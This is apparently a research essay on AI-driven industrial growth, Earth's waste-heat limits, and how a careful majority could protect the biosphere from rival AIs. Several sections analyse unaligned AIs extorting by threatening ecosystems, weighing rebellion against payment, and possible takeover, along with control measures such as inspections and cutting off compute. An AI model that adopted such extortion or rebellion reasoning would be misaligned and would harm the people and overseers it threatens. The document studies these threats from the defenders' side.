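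### How quickly the doublings could come

UC San Diego's *Outer limits diminishing resources* describes Murphy's calculation that if energy use kept growing tenfold each century, as it has in the past, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years. The same growth would reach the 1% limit in about 180 years, which leaves plenty of time to learn how to build in space.

Binder thinks machines could shorten this enormously, because the supply of workers currently limits production. A second factory is of little use if nobody can staff it. If AI can run robots as well as people run machines, the economy can manufacture its workforce and put most of its output into expanding.

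To estimate the speed, Binder uses government *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining needed to make a given amount of aluminium. He combines these with figures for the equipment each industry owns to calculate how long the whole system would take to produce a copy of itself. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries and imply that the economy would double roughly every year with no new inventions. When Binder includes construction delays, it still doubles in well under two years, and if half of all output goes to consumption, it doubles every 20 months.

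The first doublings would be slower, because today's economy produces many consumer goods and services but few machine tools. In Binder's model of the changeover, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If the next four doublings took a year each, industry would reach the waste-heat limit about ten years after the start.

Giving up fossil fuels to spare the climate would slow the careful side's growth well before then, because oil wells and gas-fired power stations already exist and take less energy to build than the solar farms that would replace them. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder puts the fastest possible growth at 1.15 a year with the present mix of energy and 0.48 with solar electricity. These are continuous rates, so the doubling times are about 7 months and 17 months. If the two sides started out even and only the rival kept using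 fossil fuels, two years at these rates would cut the careful side's share from half to about 21%.

This handicap could be temporary. A rival that relied on oil would soon run short, since *The AI industrial explosion part 1* finds that building an economy four times the size of today's would largely exhaust the reserves. Solar panels could also become much quicker to reproduce. Manufacturers now build them to last 25 years, so most of their material is for durability. In an industry that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last longer than it takes to replace itself. Binder sketches a system of thin panels that last one year, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of cable, and finds that it would generate the energy used to make its materials in about ten days. With factories and delays included, solar power could double in ten days to a month, and a careful accumulator would then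 no longer be at a disadvantage for avoiding coal.

Others have reached similarly short doubling times with different arguments. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that standard growth theory makes a doubling every month or so plausible once factories can produce substitutes for workers. Shulman also expects the doubling time for energy to fall to about a month, partly because living things double faster than that. Duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and some photosynthetic bacteria double in 12 hours.

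*The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's analysis for the research group Forethought, also uses biology, but as an upper bound on speed. One reader objected that evolution has no reason to have found the fastest possible design, so biology should give a lower bound instead. Binder's comparison suggests caution about both bounds. Algae reproduce quickly but cannot generate electricity, hold up a roof or carry power across a continent, and an industrial economy must do all three.

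One reader of the first part of Binder's series expected advanced computer chips to limit growth, because their supply chain is complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long waits by building more capacity. He is less confident in the fourth part, where he allows that chips, robots and vehicles might be harder to multiply than power stations. Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. A third answered that self-reproducing factories do not need customers, and that an arms race has no natural limit. The arms race argument applies here too, because two accumulators that feared each other would have the same reason to keep building.

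Robot production is growing more slowly than in any of these estimates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts its average doubling time at about three years. It also finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, which is still about 30 times present output, or nearly five doublings.

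A review of the wider debate, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), finds explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted, with regulation and physical bottlenecks among the main unknowns. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his estimates. Someone else reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum and similarly objected that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right. The yearly figure deserves more weight than the monthly ones because it rests on methods that factories already use, but even it assumes robots as capable as human workers, which nobody has built.

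The doubling time has its largest effect on how much is lost by being late. In the toy race, suppose space opens exactly one year after the careful side reaches the limit.

| Doubling time | Time to reach the limit | Share from an even start if space is a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 180 years | 49% |
| 2 years | 12 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 6 years | 33% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 1% |

In the last row, the rival's lead would be even greater if it didn't reach its own ceiling after six and a half months. A lone AI that delayed by a month would lose access to almost no galaxies, but the careful side here would lose a full doubling.

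Very fast growth makes preservation easier in one way, because heat takes time to warm the sea. If industry doubled every month through nine doublings, the total waste heat would warm the top 70 metres of the ocean by only about 0.4 °C. The same growth with yearly doublings would release 12 times as much heat, enough to warm that water by several degrees. In a very fast race, a careful AI could therefore exceed the limit for a few months without greatly harming the average climate, though it would badly damage rivers and coasts near its factories.

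Using this allowance would be dangerous. If the AI could not start moving its industry into space on time, and merely held its industry on Earth at that level, the surface would warm by up to 3 °C within a year. The AI would then have to switch off seven eighths of its machines just as its rival was pulling ahead. It would need very good reasons to believe its own schedule before using the allowance.

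### When industry could leave the Earth

Space has room for industry to keep growing and to shed its heat. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman expects heat on Earth to push computing off the planet, because chips have little need to be near people. None of these growth estimates includes a date for the move, so N in the toy race is a guess.

Rockets alone could start moving industry off Earth but could hardly finish the job. As a toy estimate, a large methane rocket burns about 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it puts into orbit. A satellite that generated 100 watts per kilogram would produce that much energy in about two months. If an AI used as much power as the waste-heat limit allows, 1% of that power could launch 760 million tonnes of these satellites a year. Each year's satellites would generate nearly four times the power humanity uses today.

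But this would be only about 6% of the power the accumulator already had on the ground. To double its total power in a year this way, it would have to use a sixth of its energy for rocket fuel and launch more than 300,000 large rockets a day, and the exhaust might damage the atmosphere as much as the heat it was trying to avoid. Fast growth beyond the limit needs mines and factories in space that can make more mines and factories. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury assumes such a system, but nobody has yet built even a small version.

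Such an industry would also start small. Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of panels would yield about three gigawatts, and that output would have to double nearly 19 times to match the waste-heat limit on Earth. The careful side can shorten its wait by starting the industry long before it needs the full output. This depends more on knowledge than on size, so a side that stops growing on Earth may still keep up in the technology it needs.

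### Where data centres stand today

Present-day AI is far below the global limit. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. That is one part in 25,000 of the 1% limit, so their electricity use would have to double between 14 and 15 times to reach it by itself. If ordinary solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre supplied this electricity, they would cover about 4,700 square kilometres, or 0.003% of the Earth's land.

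The water used to cool data centres matters very little to the biosphere as a whole, but it could matter quite a lot in a dry river basin with several data centres. Li and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could have evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water for cooling, which is a little over a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool.

So far, grid capacity has limited data centre construction, rather than the Earth's ability to radiate heat into space. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and lifted the pause in 2022. In Ireland, where data centres used about a fifth of all metered electricity in 2023, the grid operator became unwilling to connect more around Dublin. Such restrictions slow local construction but don't necessarily slow it worldwide. Shulman expects the same in an economy run by machines, because if the United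 States held back, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could invite the builders in and multiply its income a hundredfold. Binder makes a similar point about neighbouring American states.

The source of the electricity is a more immediate problem for the biosphere. Scientific American's *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* warns that data centres could consume the gains from cheap solar power. If new panels only power new computers, old coal plants keep running, and greenhouse gases do far more harm than the heat from the chips. The title overstates the case, since demand from data centres can also pay for solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built. But carbon dioxide emitted now will still be warming the Earth during the transition, and each tenth of a degree it adds reduces the heat an AI can release while still preserving the biosphere.

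Several companies want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and there are no local residents to object. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and said it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Its researchers thought that launch prices might fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that launching a data centre could then cost about as much as powering one on the ground.

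Computing could produce a large part of an AI economy's waste heat, and orbital data centres would move that heat off the planet. But as long as the mines, smelters and chip factories needed to build them stay on Earth, making each additional satellite will still use ore and electricity and release waste heat on the ground.

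## Threats against what must be preserved

Putting data centres in orbit would move their heat away from the biosphere, but the biosphere cannot be moved. A rival can therefore win concessions from an AI that wants to preserve it by threatening to damage it, even if the rival would gain nothing from the damage.

In the first of two examples in Christiano's 2019 post, the paperclip AI could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. People cannot make the same threat in return because the AI doesn't fall ill or need to eat, though its infrastructure may also be vulnerable.

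In the second case, an AI with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. Taylor's theorem does not rule this out, because the theorem assumes that fighting cannot reduce the resources at stake. If the threat works, the AI raises its share from 1% to 50% without building anything.

### What makes a threat work

A threat works best when the victim believes it, the side making it would lose little by carrying it out, and the victim can't threaten anything comparable in return.

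A toy calculation shows how credible the threat in Christiano's second example must be for the majority to be better off giving in. The majority holds 99 units and the AI holds 1. If the majority agrees to an even split, it keeps 50. If it refuses, it can expect to keep 99 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the AI carries out the threat. Giving in is better only if p is above about 49%. If the AI asks for only 4 units, giving in is better once p exceeds about 4%.

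An AI that destroyed the world would also destroy its own 1%, which gives the majority some reason to doubt the threat. An accumulator indifferent to the biosphere could destroy only that and lose just the resources it used in the attack. Threats against a specific asset are therefore easier to believe than threats to destroy everything.

Once the majority has refused, carrying out the threat no longer brings a ransom. The rival AI might do it anyway to make its next threat more believable, or because it had bound itself in advance to attack if refused. But it also has a reason to leave the biosphere alone, since protecting the biosphere slows its competitor. In the earlier toy race, restraint cut the careful side's share from half to 11% if space opened to industry three doublings after that side reached its heat limit. If the rival had destroyed the biosphere before the careful side reached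 that limit, the careful side would have had no reason to stop building and might have kept nearly half. A rival that thinks ahead may prefer to threaten the biosphere without harming it, at least until industry has moved into space and the heat limit no longer slows anyone down.

Early in the transition, the rival also needs people to run the power stations and chip factories, so causing a plague or famine would damage its own supplies. This protection disappears as robots take over the work, and by the end of the transition the rival could carry out such a threat with little harm to itself.

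### What it takes to defend a known target

Suppose, as a toy example, that the biosphere accounts for 20% of everything the majority values, and that an attack on it would succeed half the time. The expected loss is 10%. If the majority gives up 5% of the total value to build a defence that reduces the attack's chance of success to one in ten, the expected loss from the attack falls to 2%, for a total loss of 7%. The defence is worthwhile, but the majority still loses 7% that a rival indifferent to the biosphere would keep.

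The example assumes that the attack is certain. If its probability is instead a, the expected loss is 10a per cent without the defence and 5 + 2a per cent with it. The defence then reduces the expected loss only if an attack is more than 62.5% likely, unless it also deters the rival from attacking.

The example also has the defence take the 5% only once. If it takes 5% of investment in every round of building, the effect is the same as the earlier 5% drag on growth, which reduced an even start to an 18% share.

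Defenders also have to cover every weak point, because an attacker needs only one. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem and uses it to explain why attack has often won in the past. How badly it affects an aligned AI depends on what people want preserved. Suppose a rival attacks 100 protected places, and each attack independently has a 1% chance of success. If people insist that every place survive unaltered, there is a 63% chance that they lose something irreplaceable. If any 90 of the 100 would be enough, the chance of failure is less than one in a million. A rival therefore has many more ways to threaten an AI that must preserve a list of particular places than one that must only keep the biosphere functioning.

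People can become less dependent on nature without becoming safer. According to The National's *Iran war's final victim could be the Gulf's fragile environment* (2026), desalination supplies 86% to 100% of household water in the Gulf states other than Saudi Arabia. The article also reports that Iran bombed electricity and water plants in Kuwait during this year's war. A few large plants are easier to disable than a river system, and enclosed habitats that made all their own air and food would have the same weakness. Storing humans somewhere hidden would remove one target but would not protect the forests.

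### Environmental destruction in war

The largest deliberate example in modern times is the burning of Kuwait's oil fields. In August 1990, the month Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraq's leaders decided to destroy Kuwait's oil industry if anyone drove them out. When that happened early in 1991, Iraqi forces ignited or damaged more than 750 of Kuwait's 943 wells, according to the US Department of Defense. The wells released an estimated four to six million barrels of oil a day. Crews capped the last well on 6 November, more than eight months after the fighting ended.

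Iraq also released oil into the Gulf. *Guerre du Golfe*, by Cedre, a French organisation that specialises in water pollution, gives a total of 700,000 to 900,000 tonnes, which would make this the largest oil spill in history. The National gives a lower figure of about four million barrels, or roughly 550,000 tonnes.

Repairing the damage has taken far longer than causing it. The UN Compensation Commission's *State of Kuwait* lists 114 square kilometres of desert badly damaged by oil lakes, more than 26 million cubic metres of contaminated material, and pollution in the only two freshwater aquifers in northern Kuwait. The commission awarded Kuwait about $3 billion for environmental repairs, including some $2.26 billion for the oil lakes, or about $20 million per square kilometre. The National's *Gulf nations urged to tackle 'unprecedented' environmental damage from Iran war* (2026) reports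 that the clean-up is still going on more than three decades later.

Iraq never explained the sabotage, but the US Department of Defense lists several plausible motives: to leave nothing worth recapturing, to hinder the advancing armies, and to hurt a competitor in the oil market. Most of the environmental damage was probably a side effect of these aims. An accumulator indifferent to the biosphere could likewise destroy a habitat while fighting over something else, without ever having threatened to.

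The example is much weaker evidence that anyone could destroy the whole biosphere. The oil lakes covered about 0.6% of Kuwait, and the fires did not cause the worldwide climate disaster some scientists had feared. A government that controlled a whole country and had months to prepare ruined some places for decades but left the biosphere largely intact. A much more capable AI might do far worse, though the Kuwaiti figures are no guide to how much worse.

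Not every war does this much damage. In The National's *Environmental impact of Iran war ‘could pollute land, sea and air’* (2026), Doug Weir, director of the British non-profit Conflict and Environment Observatory, described "a wide range of attacks on environmentally risky infrastructure" in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, but no spills on the scale of 1991. He warned that restricted satellite images and continued fighting had left the damage poorly recorded. He also said that nature recovers fairly quickly in some places, although what comes back may be very different. Someone who wants a functioning biosphere might accept the replacement, unless they share Elliot's view of the original dunes.

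### The rival's own weak points

The same war showed that machines are vulnerable too. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the disruption was local because companies can move their work to other sites. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology, told AP that losing one data centre is usually unimportant, but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. He added that data centres are hard to hide.

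The damage lasted longer than the first reports suggested. The sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline after six months, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones, but customers with a copy elsewhere still had their data.

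The main difference between a data centre and a forest such as the Amazon is that the forest cannot be backed up. An AI can copy its goals and knowledge to a hundred sites, so destroying one site removes computing power but nothing unique. A strike on a rival's machines can still hurt it, because it needs computing power to grow. In a toy race between two equals whose industry doubles every year, a rival that lost half its machines would fall a full year behind, and its share of the total would drop from 50% to 33%.

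AI data centres are also more tempting targets than the ones Iran hit. They tend to be much larger, and The Wall Street Journal puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. At that price, the five-gigawatt complex planned for Abu Dhabi would put at least $250 billion of buildings and equipment in one place. Emirati officials have suggested building underground and placing anti-drone defences nearby, which would add to the cost. An owner of machines therefore has to spend money defending them or risk losing them, even if it has no forest to protect.

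Chip production is even harder to replace than a data centre. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips in 2019. Advanced factories have since opened elsewhere, including in Arizona, but these factories still depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. An AI that lost access to new chips would keep running for years on the ones it had, but it could not double its computing power.

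This does not offset the threat to the biosphere, because an aligned AI runs on the same kind of chips in the same kind of buildings. Both sides have to defend their machines, but only the aligned AI also has to defend the biosphere. Infrastructure would even the contest only if the rival's machines were more exposed than the aligned AI's, or harder to replace. That might well be true of a small rival with a few rented data centres, but it would not be true of a large one with its own mines, reactors and chip factories.

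### Whether attack beats defence

People disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage, even with today's technology. In an online discussion of the strategy-stealing assumption, one participant claimed that attack is now so much easier than defence that a group with only 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of defeating everyone else. The participant argued that the majority could not rely on copying the attacker's strategy, because it would be defeated before it could respond.

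Someone else replied that the assumption is only that if one side has a good strategy, an equally good one exists for the other, not that the other side should copy the first. This is correct, and it answers the part of the gunfighter example that concerns copying. For instance, the majority could also strike first, with far more force.

But the majority can't strike first unless it knows its opponent exists, and a small group planning an attack has good reason to hide. The reply is even weaker when the threat is against a specific asset. If the rival's best strategy is to threaten the one thing its opponent cannot replace, the careful side cannot make the same threat unless the rival also has something irreplaceable. The participant gave no calculation for the 0.25% figure, so it shows how strongly one person believes in the advantage of attacking but is poor evidence of how large that advantage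 is.

History gives some grounds for optimism. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths do not measure this balance, since strong defenders can make a war last longer and kill more people. It adds that a temporary advantage is enough if the winner uses it to take power permanently, as conquering states have often done.

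The same reply gives another reason past wars may be a poor guide. A state that invents a new weapon usually has to find a defence against it, because its enemies will copy the weapon. An AI that no longer needed human labour might not need a defence against a weapon that harmed only living things. A commenter adds that the victor in nearly every human war hopes to have somewhere habitable left afterwards. An AI that accumulates resources and is indifferent to the biosphere does not need a habitable place, so one of the oldest limits on destruction in war would not apply to it.

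Much of this argument uses "offence" and "defence" too loosely. *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* observes that people who work on preventing pandemics often describe their field as currently "offense-dominant", then argues that the idea is widely misunderstood. Even if attack has the advantage in biology, it may not have one against a forest or a data centre. The balance could also differ between the Earth and deep space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, though Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. Even if they are right, the advantage that keeps distant galaxies safe might not protect the biosphere, which is on a single planet near everyone's first factories.

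### Paying, refusing or deterring

A careful accumulator that receives a threat can pay, refuse or threaten something in return. The table continues the toy example in which the biosphere is worth 20% to the majority and an undefended attack succeeds half the time. The figures for the ransom and the chances of attack are also invented.

| Response | Expected cost to the majority |
|---|---|
| Pay a ransom of 4% once | 4% |
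| Pay the same ransom three times | 12% |
| Refuse, and the rival certainly attacks | 10% |
| Refuse, and the rival attacks with a one-in-five chance | 2% |
| Spend 1% on a deterrent that leaves a one-in-five chance of attack | 3% |
| Spend 5% on defence, and the rival certainly attacks | 7% |

Giving in to a rival AI's threat once leaves the biosphere just as exposed, teaches the rival that threats work, and makes it stronger. If the majority gives 4 of its 99 units to a rival that has 1, the majority loses about 4% of its holdings and the rival's grow fivefold. A rival that doubles its industry every year would need more than two years to grow that much. Three such transfers exceed what the majority would expect to lose if it refused and the rival attacked.

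Refusing on principle works because a rival has no reason to make a threat if it is sure that the majority will never give in. The majority has to convince rivals of this before they make a threat, which is difficult for an AI that does what people want, because frightened people may order it to give in. A rival could also commit first to attacking unless its demands are met. If both sides have made unbreakable commitments, the biosphere is lost and neither side gains anything.

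The policy also has to distinguish extortion from an honest offer. A rival that wants reactors for its own use gives up a real benefit if it stops building them, so offering it something in return may be sensible. If it builds reactors only to get something for stopping, refusing is better. The two cases can look identical from outside, and a clever rival would try to disguise extortion as an honest offer.

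Refusal does not stop a rival that expects to gain from the destruction itself, as Iraq apparently did. Against such a rival, the majority needs a defence or a deterrent. The natural deterrent is a threat to the rival's chips and power supply, which it would most dislike losing. The threat is also fairly believable, because the majority would have a reason to carry it out: punishing the rival would not bring a forest back, but it would weaken a competitor.

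How well deterrence works, however, depends heavily on the size of the rival. Suppose an AI demands 4 units and loses everything it has if the majority refuses. An AI with 50 units should make the demand only if it is more than about 93% sure that the majority will give in. An AI with 1 unit needs to be only 20% sure, or 2% sure if it demands an even split. Deterrence therefore works worst in Christiano's second example, where the AI making the threat has almost nothing to lose. Against such an AI, the majority would do better to use its enormous advantage to find the AI and cut off its computing power before it can make a serious threat.

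A deterrent can also fail against larger opponents. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, used chemical or biological weapons, or supported terrorism against the coalition (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1991). Iraq's foreign minister refused to accept the letter and the White House then published it (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*), but Iraqi forces still burned the wells.

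Iraq's leaders did not use chemical weapons against the coalition. Bush's warning may have been part of the reason, but nobody can be sure. They had made their plan for the oil fields five months earlier, and by the time most of the wells were burning, they were losing Kuwait whatever they did. Iraq's eventual penalty for the environmental damage was largely financial. In *What can we learn from the UN post-war compensation system* (2016), the Conflict and Environment Observatory describes the UN claims system behind that penalty as a first for an international armed conflict.

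An AI that is losing a race could be in much the same position as Iraq's retreating army. If it expects the majority to switch it off anyway, a threat to destroy its chips gives it no reason to spare the biosphere. The majority can deter it only by leaving it something to lose, such as a small but secure share of resources that it keeps as long as the biosphere is unharmed.

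## Lowering the cost with common rules, relocation and storage

A careful AI cannot save the biosphere just by limiting its own industry, because its rival is heating the same planet. In the earlier toy race between two equal sides, industry on Earth reaches the waste-heat limit after six doublings, and industry in space can grow on its own three doublings later.

| Who stops at the limit | Careful side's final share | Warming before feedbacks when space opens |
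|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 50% | 0.7 °C |
| Only the careful side | 11% | 3.4 °C |
| Neither side | 50% | 6 °C |

Restraint by the careful side alone still helps, because the warming would be worse if that side kept building too. But a limit on both sides would protect far more without reducing the careful side's share.

A common limit would delay both sides by three doublings. If industry doubles every year, the delay is three years, and at Ord's rate less than a billionth of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach in that time. But the rival could get an 89% share if it alone ignored the limit, and it doesn't care about the warming.

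The careful side could try to remove this temptation by announcing that it will respect the limit only as long as the rival does. A rival that believed this would expect to end up with half either way, so it would have little reason to break the limit. But if the rival did break it, the careful side would have to help overheat the planet it wants to save, and the rival might reasonably doubt that it would. A rule enforced with inspectors and penalties would not depend on that threat.

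### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Christiano said that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of having to match it. In Taylor's game, players can only choose an action and collect a share. Real governments and companies can also inspect factories, refuse to sell chips, cut off electricity or use force, and they can do most of this without harming the biosphere.

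The careful majority has to enforce a limit early. In the toy race with a 99-to-1 lead, it still has about 12 times as much industry as its rival after nine doublings, so it could probably enforce one. After about 12.5 doublings the two sides are almost equal, and enforcing a limit would mean an evenly matched war.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggests that if strategy-stealing is unworkable, people could try to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, either by coordinating the world's governments or by gaining a big enough advantage to take over the world. A limit on industrial heat requires much less than either, since it only has to stop one way of growing.

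Even this works only if the majority stays united. In his replies, Christiano worries that some people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea to them. A rule aimed only at known enemies would miss these people, so the rule should cover everyone who runs machines on a large scale.

### Limits, inspections and penalties

Outsiders must be able to check whether everyone is respecting the limit.

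| What the rule limits | How others could check it | How someone might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | Infrared satellites and inspections of power stations | Release warm water deep in the ocean |
| Land use | Satellite images | Drain or poison a habitat without clearing it |
| Greenhouse gases | Air measurements and fuel records | Let gas leak where there are few instruments |

A violation of the heat limit large enough to matter would be hard to hide. If one of two equal sides doubled its industry after reaching the limit, it would add about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 30 times the power people use today. But a data centre used to design weapons could easily stay within the limit, so a heat rule would not replace other controls on dangerous AI.

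To deter cheating, a penalty has to take away more than the rival gains, which is difficult when the gain compounds. Suppose, in the even toy race, that the rival completes all three extra doublings before anyone acts and has eight times the careful side's industry. If the penalty destroys half of that industry, the rival still ends up with 80% of the total, so it would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught. The penalty would have to destroy seven eighths of the rival's industry to bring it back to an even share. If inspectors might miss the violation, a penalty that destroyed all of the rival's industry would deter it only if the chance of detection were more than 44%.

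If inspectors catch the rival after one extra doubling, destroying half of its industry is enough. Early detection therefore allows much milder penalties and gives the rival less time to become too strong to punish. Annual inspections might be adequate if industry doubled every two years, but they would be useless if it doubled every month.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Governments have already agreed to keep mining out of Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, and its members added the ban in the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991), which took effect in 1998. The ban is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

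In 1988 governments finalised an agreement that would have allowed carefully regulated mining in Antarctica, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). Australia and France decided not to bring it into force, and Australia pushed for the complete ban instead.

The ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. It becomes easier to change that year. Until then, every state with a vote must agree to lift it. Afterwards, any of these states can request a review conference, which could adopt a change if a majority of members support it, including three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. The change would have to include binding rules for mining, and all 26 would have to ratify it.

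The Protocol also lets any member withdraw if a change to the ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption. Withdrawal takes effect two years after the member gives notice, so a state that wanted to mine could be free to do so about five years after winning the vote. That is a short wait for an oil field, but an industry that doubled every year would double five times in that period. A similar exit clause in a heat treaty would hold a rival back for most of the transition, if the rival obeyed it.

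Any state with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty can send observers to inspect other members' stations, ships and aircraft, and the inspection reports become public. If members disagree about whether something counts as mining and can't agree within a year how to settle it, any of them can refer it to arbitrators or, in some cases, to the International Court of Justice. The arbitrators can order emergency measures within two months of choosing their chair. The annual treaty meetings are closed, though Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, reports that this year's minutes came out in record time.

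Penalties are the weakest part of the system. Each member has to enforce the Protocol through its own laws, and if a country that never joined does damage, members only have to draw that country's attention to it. In 2005 members adopted an annex on who pays for environmental emergencies, but it was still not in force 20 years later. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) lists nine states that had not approved it, including the United States, China, India and Japan. A system like this would do little to deter a rival that expected to multiply its industry eightfold.

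Nobody has mined Antarctica commercially, but this is weak evidence that the ban works, because mining there might not be profitable even without it. Coleman (2024) cites a 1992 study by a US Geological Survey expert that estimated Antarctica had about 19 billion barrels of recoverable oil. Only about 6 billion barrels were likely to be in fields large enough to be commercial, and the world now uses that much in about two months. Rosgeologia, Russia's state geological surveyor, has published a much larger figure of 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas, or about 511 billion barrels, but this estimates potential resources.

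But Russia has tested the exception for science. S&P Global (2020) reported that Rosgeologia had surveyed 4,400 kilometres in the sea off Queen Maud Land to assess how much oil and gas might be there. Daily Maverick (2024) counted six seasons of Russian hydrocarbon research in the Weddell Sea since 2011. Rosgeologia insists that all its Antarctic work is scientific, and in 2024 the British foreign ministry said it had no evidence of a breach. Daily Maverick's *Battleground Antarctica (Part Two)* observes that treaty members seem unable to distinguish clearly between science and prospecting. The same ship and instruments can serve both purposes, so an inspector has to guess what the owner intends. A heat limit should not include such exceptions, since a reactor used for research warms the planet as much as any other.

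Antarctic diplomacy has done much worse where people already profit from a resource, such as krill, the small crustaceans that many whales and penguins eat. *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026) reports that two weeks of talks at CCAMLR, the Antarctic marine conservation commission, ended without agreement on better management of the krill fishery. The commission also failed to create a new marine protected area for the tenth year in a row (Heath, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, 2026). In May, China and Russia blocked stronger protection for emperor penguins at the separate treaty meeting (The Straits Times, *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*, 2026).

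These bodies decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protection. Until 2048, a single state can also stop the others from lifting the mining ban. This favours existing rules, which suggests governments should agree on a heat limit before anyone profits from exceeding it. People now use about a sixtieth of the 1% allowance, so nobody would have to close a factory to comply.

### Rivals that would refuse a deal

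A rival AI that wants paperclips would want more metal, but it wouldn't particularly want Earth's. People could therefore offer it something in exchange for obeying a limit. Carlsmith contrasts such rivals with "locusts", his name for agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no further use for them.

Carlsmith imagines agents that could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would gladly agree with its competitors that nobody should do this. Locusts would refuse because they want to burn the galaxy. They would also refuse to limit their weapons, because in his example they love building them.

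A short pause on Earth is a smaller request than sparing a galaxy. A locust that wanted to maximize its total consumption might accept a three-year wait in return for a secure claim to more resources later. One that wanted to grow as fast as possible at every moment would refuse, and the majority could only restrain it or prevent anyone from creating it.

Carlsmith concedes that he chose such agents as the competitor and that real competition may not produce them. But he expects some pressure in that direction, since agents that begin to value power for its own sake may do better than agents that don't. An audience member pointed out that the earliest examples would probably be only half locusts. These might still accept a deal, though they would probably demand more than the paperclip AI would.

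Carlsmith worries more about how much control it would take to restrain locusts. Possible measures include banning their creation and enforcing limits on reproduction, technology, military power and space settlement. He compares such control to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. Whoever held it might become a tyrant, or stop others from trying something better, as guilds and monopolies sometimes do. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of this control, at least over locusts.

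Defence in space may be easy enough to make most of this unnecessary. The commenter who gave defenders an 80% chance of having the advantage there infers that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. That figure seems to depend on locusts taking everything if defenders lacked the advantage. A 20% loss would still be enormous, and the commenter agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be hard.

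The reply is more helpful for deciding how long a rule must last. If defenders can hold distant territory, the heat limit only has to bind industry on Earth until that industry can grow elsewhere. This requires much less control than Carlsmith fears, and it need not be the start of a permanent government of the galaxy. People would still have to guard the Earth afterwards.

### Paying for cooperation

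A majority can also encourage obedience by paying for it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, proposes training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

The paper imagines an unaligned AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it values every unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. They could not afford this, and the AI might not believe the offer anyway. The paper instead recommends aiming for the utility function

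u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly extra money stops mattering. Utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI has.

Suppose that α is 0.01, a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will really pay the x dollars they promise. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

and $394 is enough. Paid as a wage to an AI that discounts future payments by 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the price rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which would still be a bargain for the work of a very capable AI.

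The deal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive the payment than to win a rebellion. According to the paper, an AI that was almost certain to win would rebel anyway, so the method suits earlier and weaker systems.

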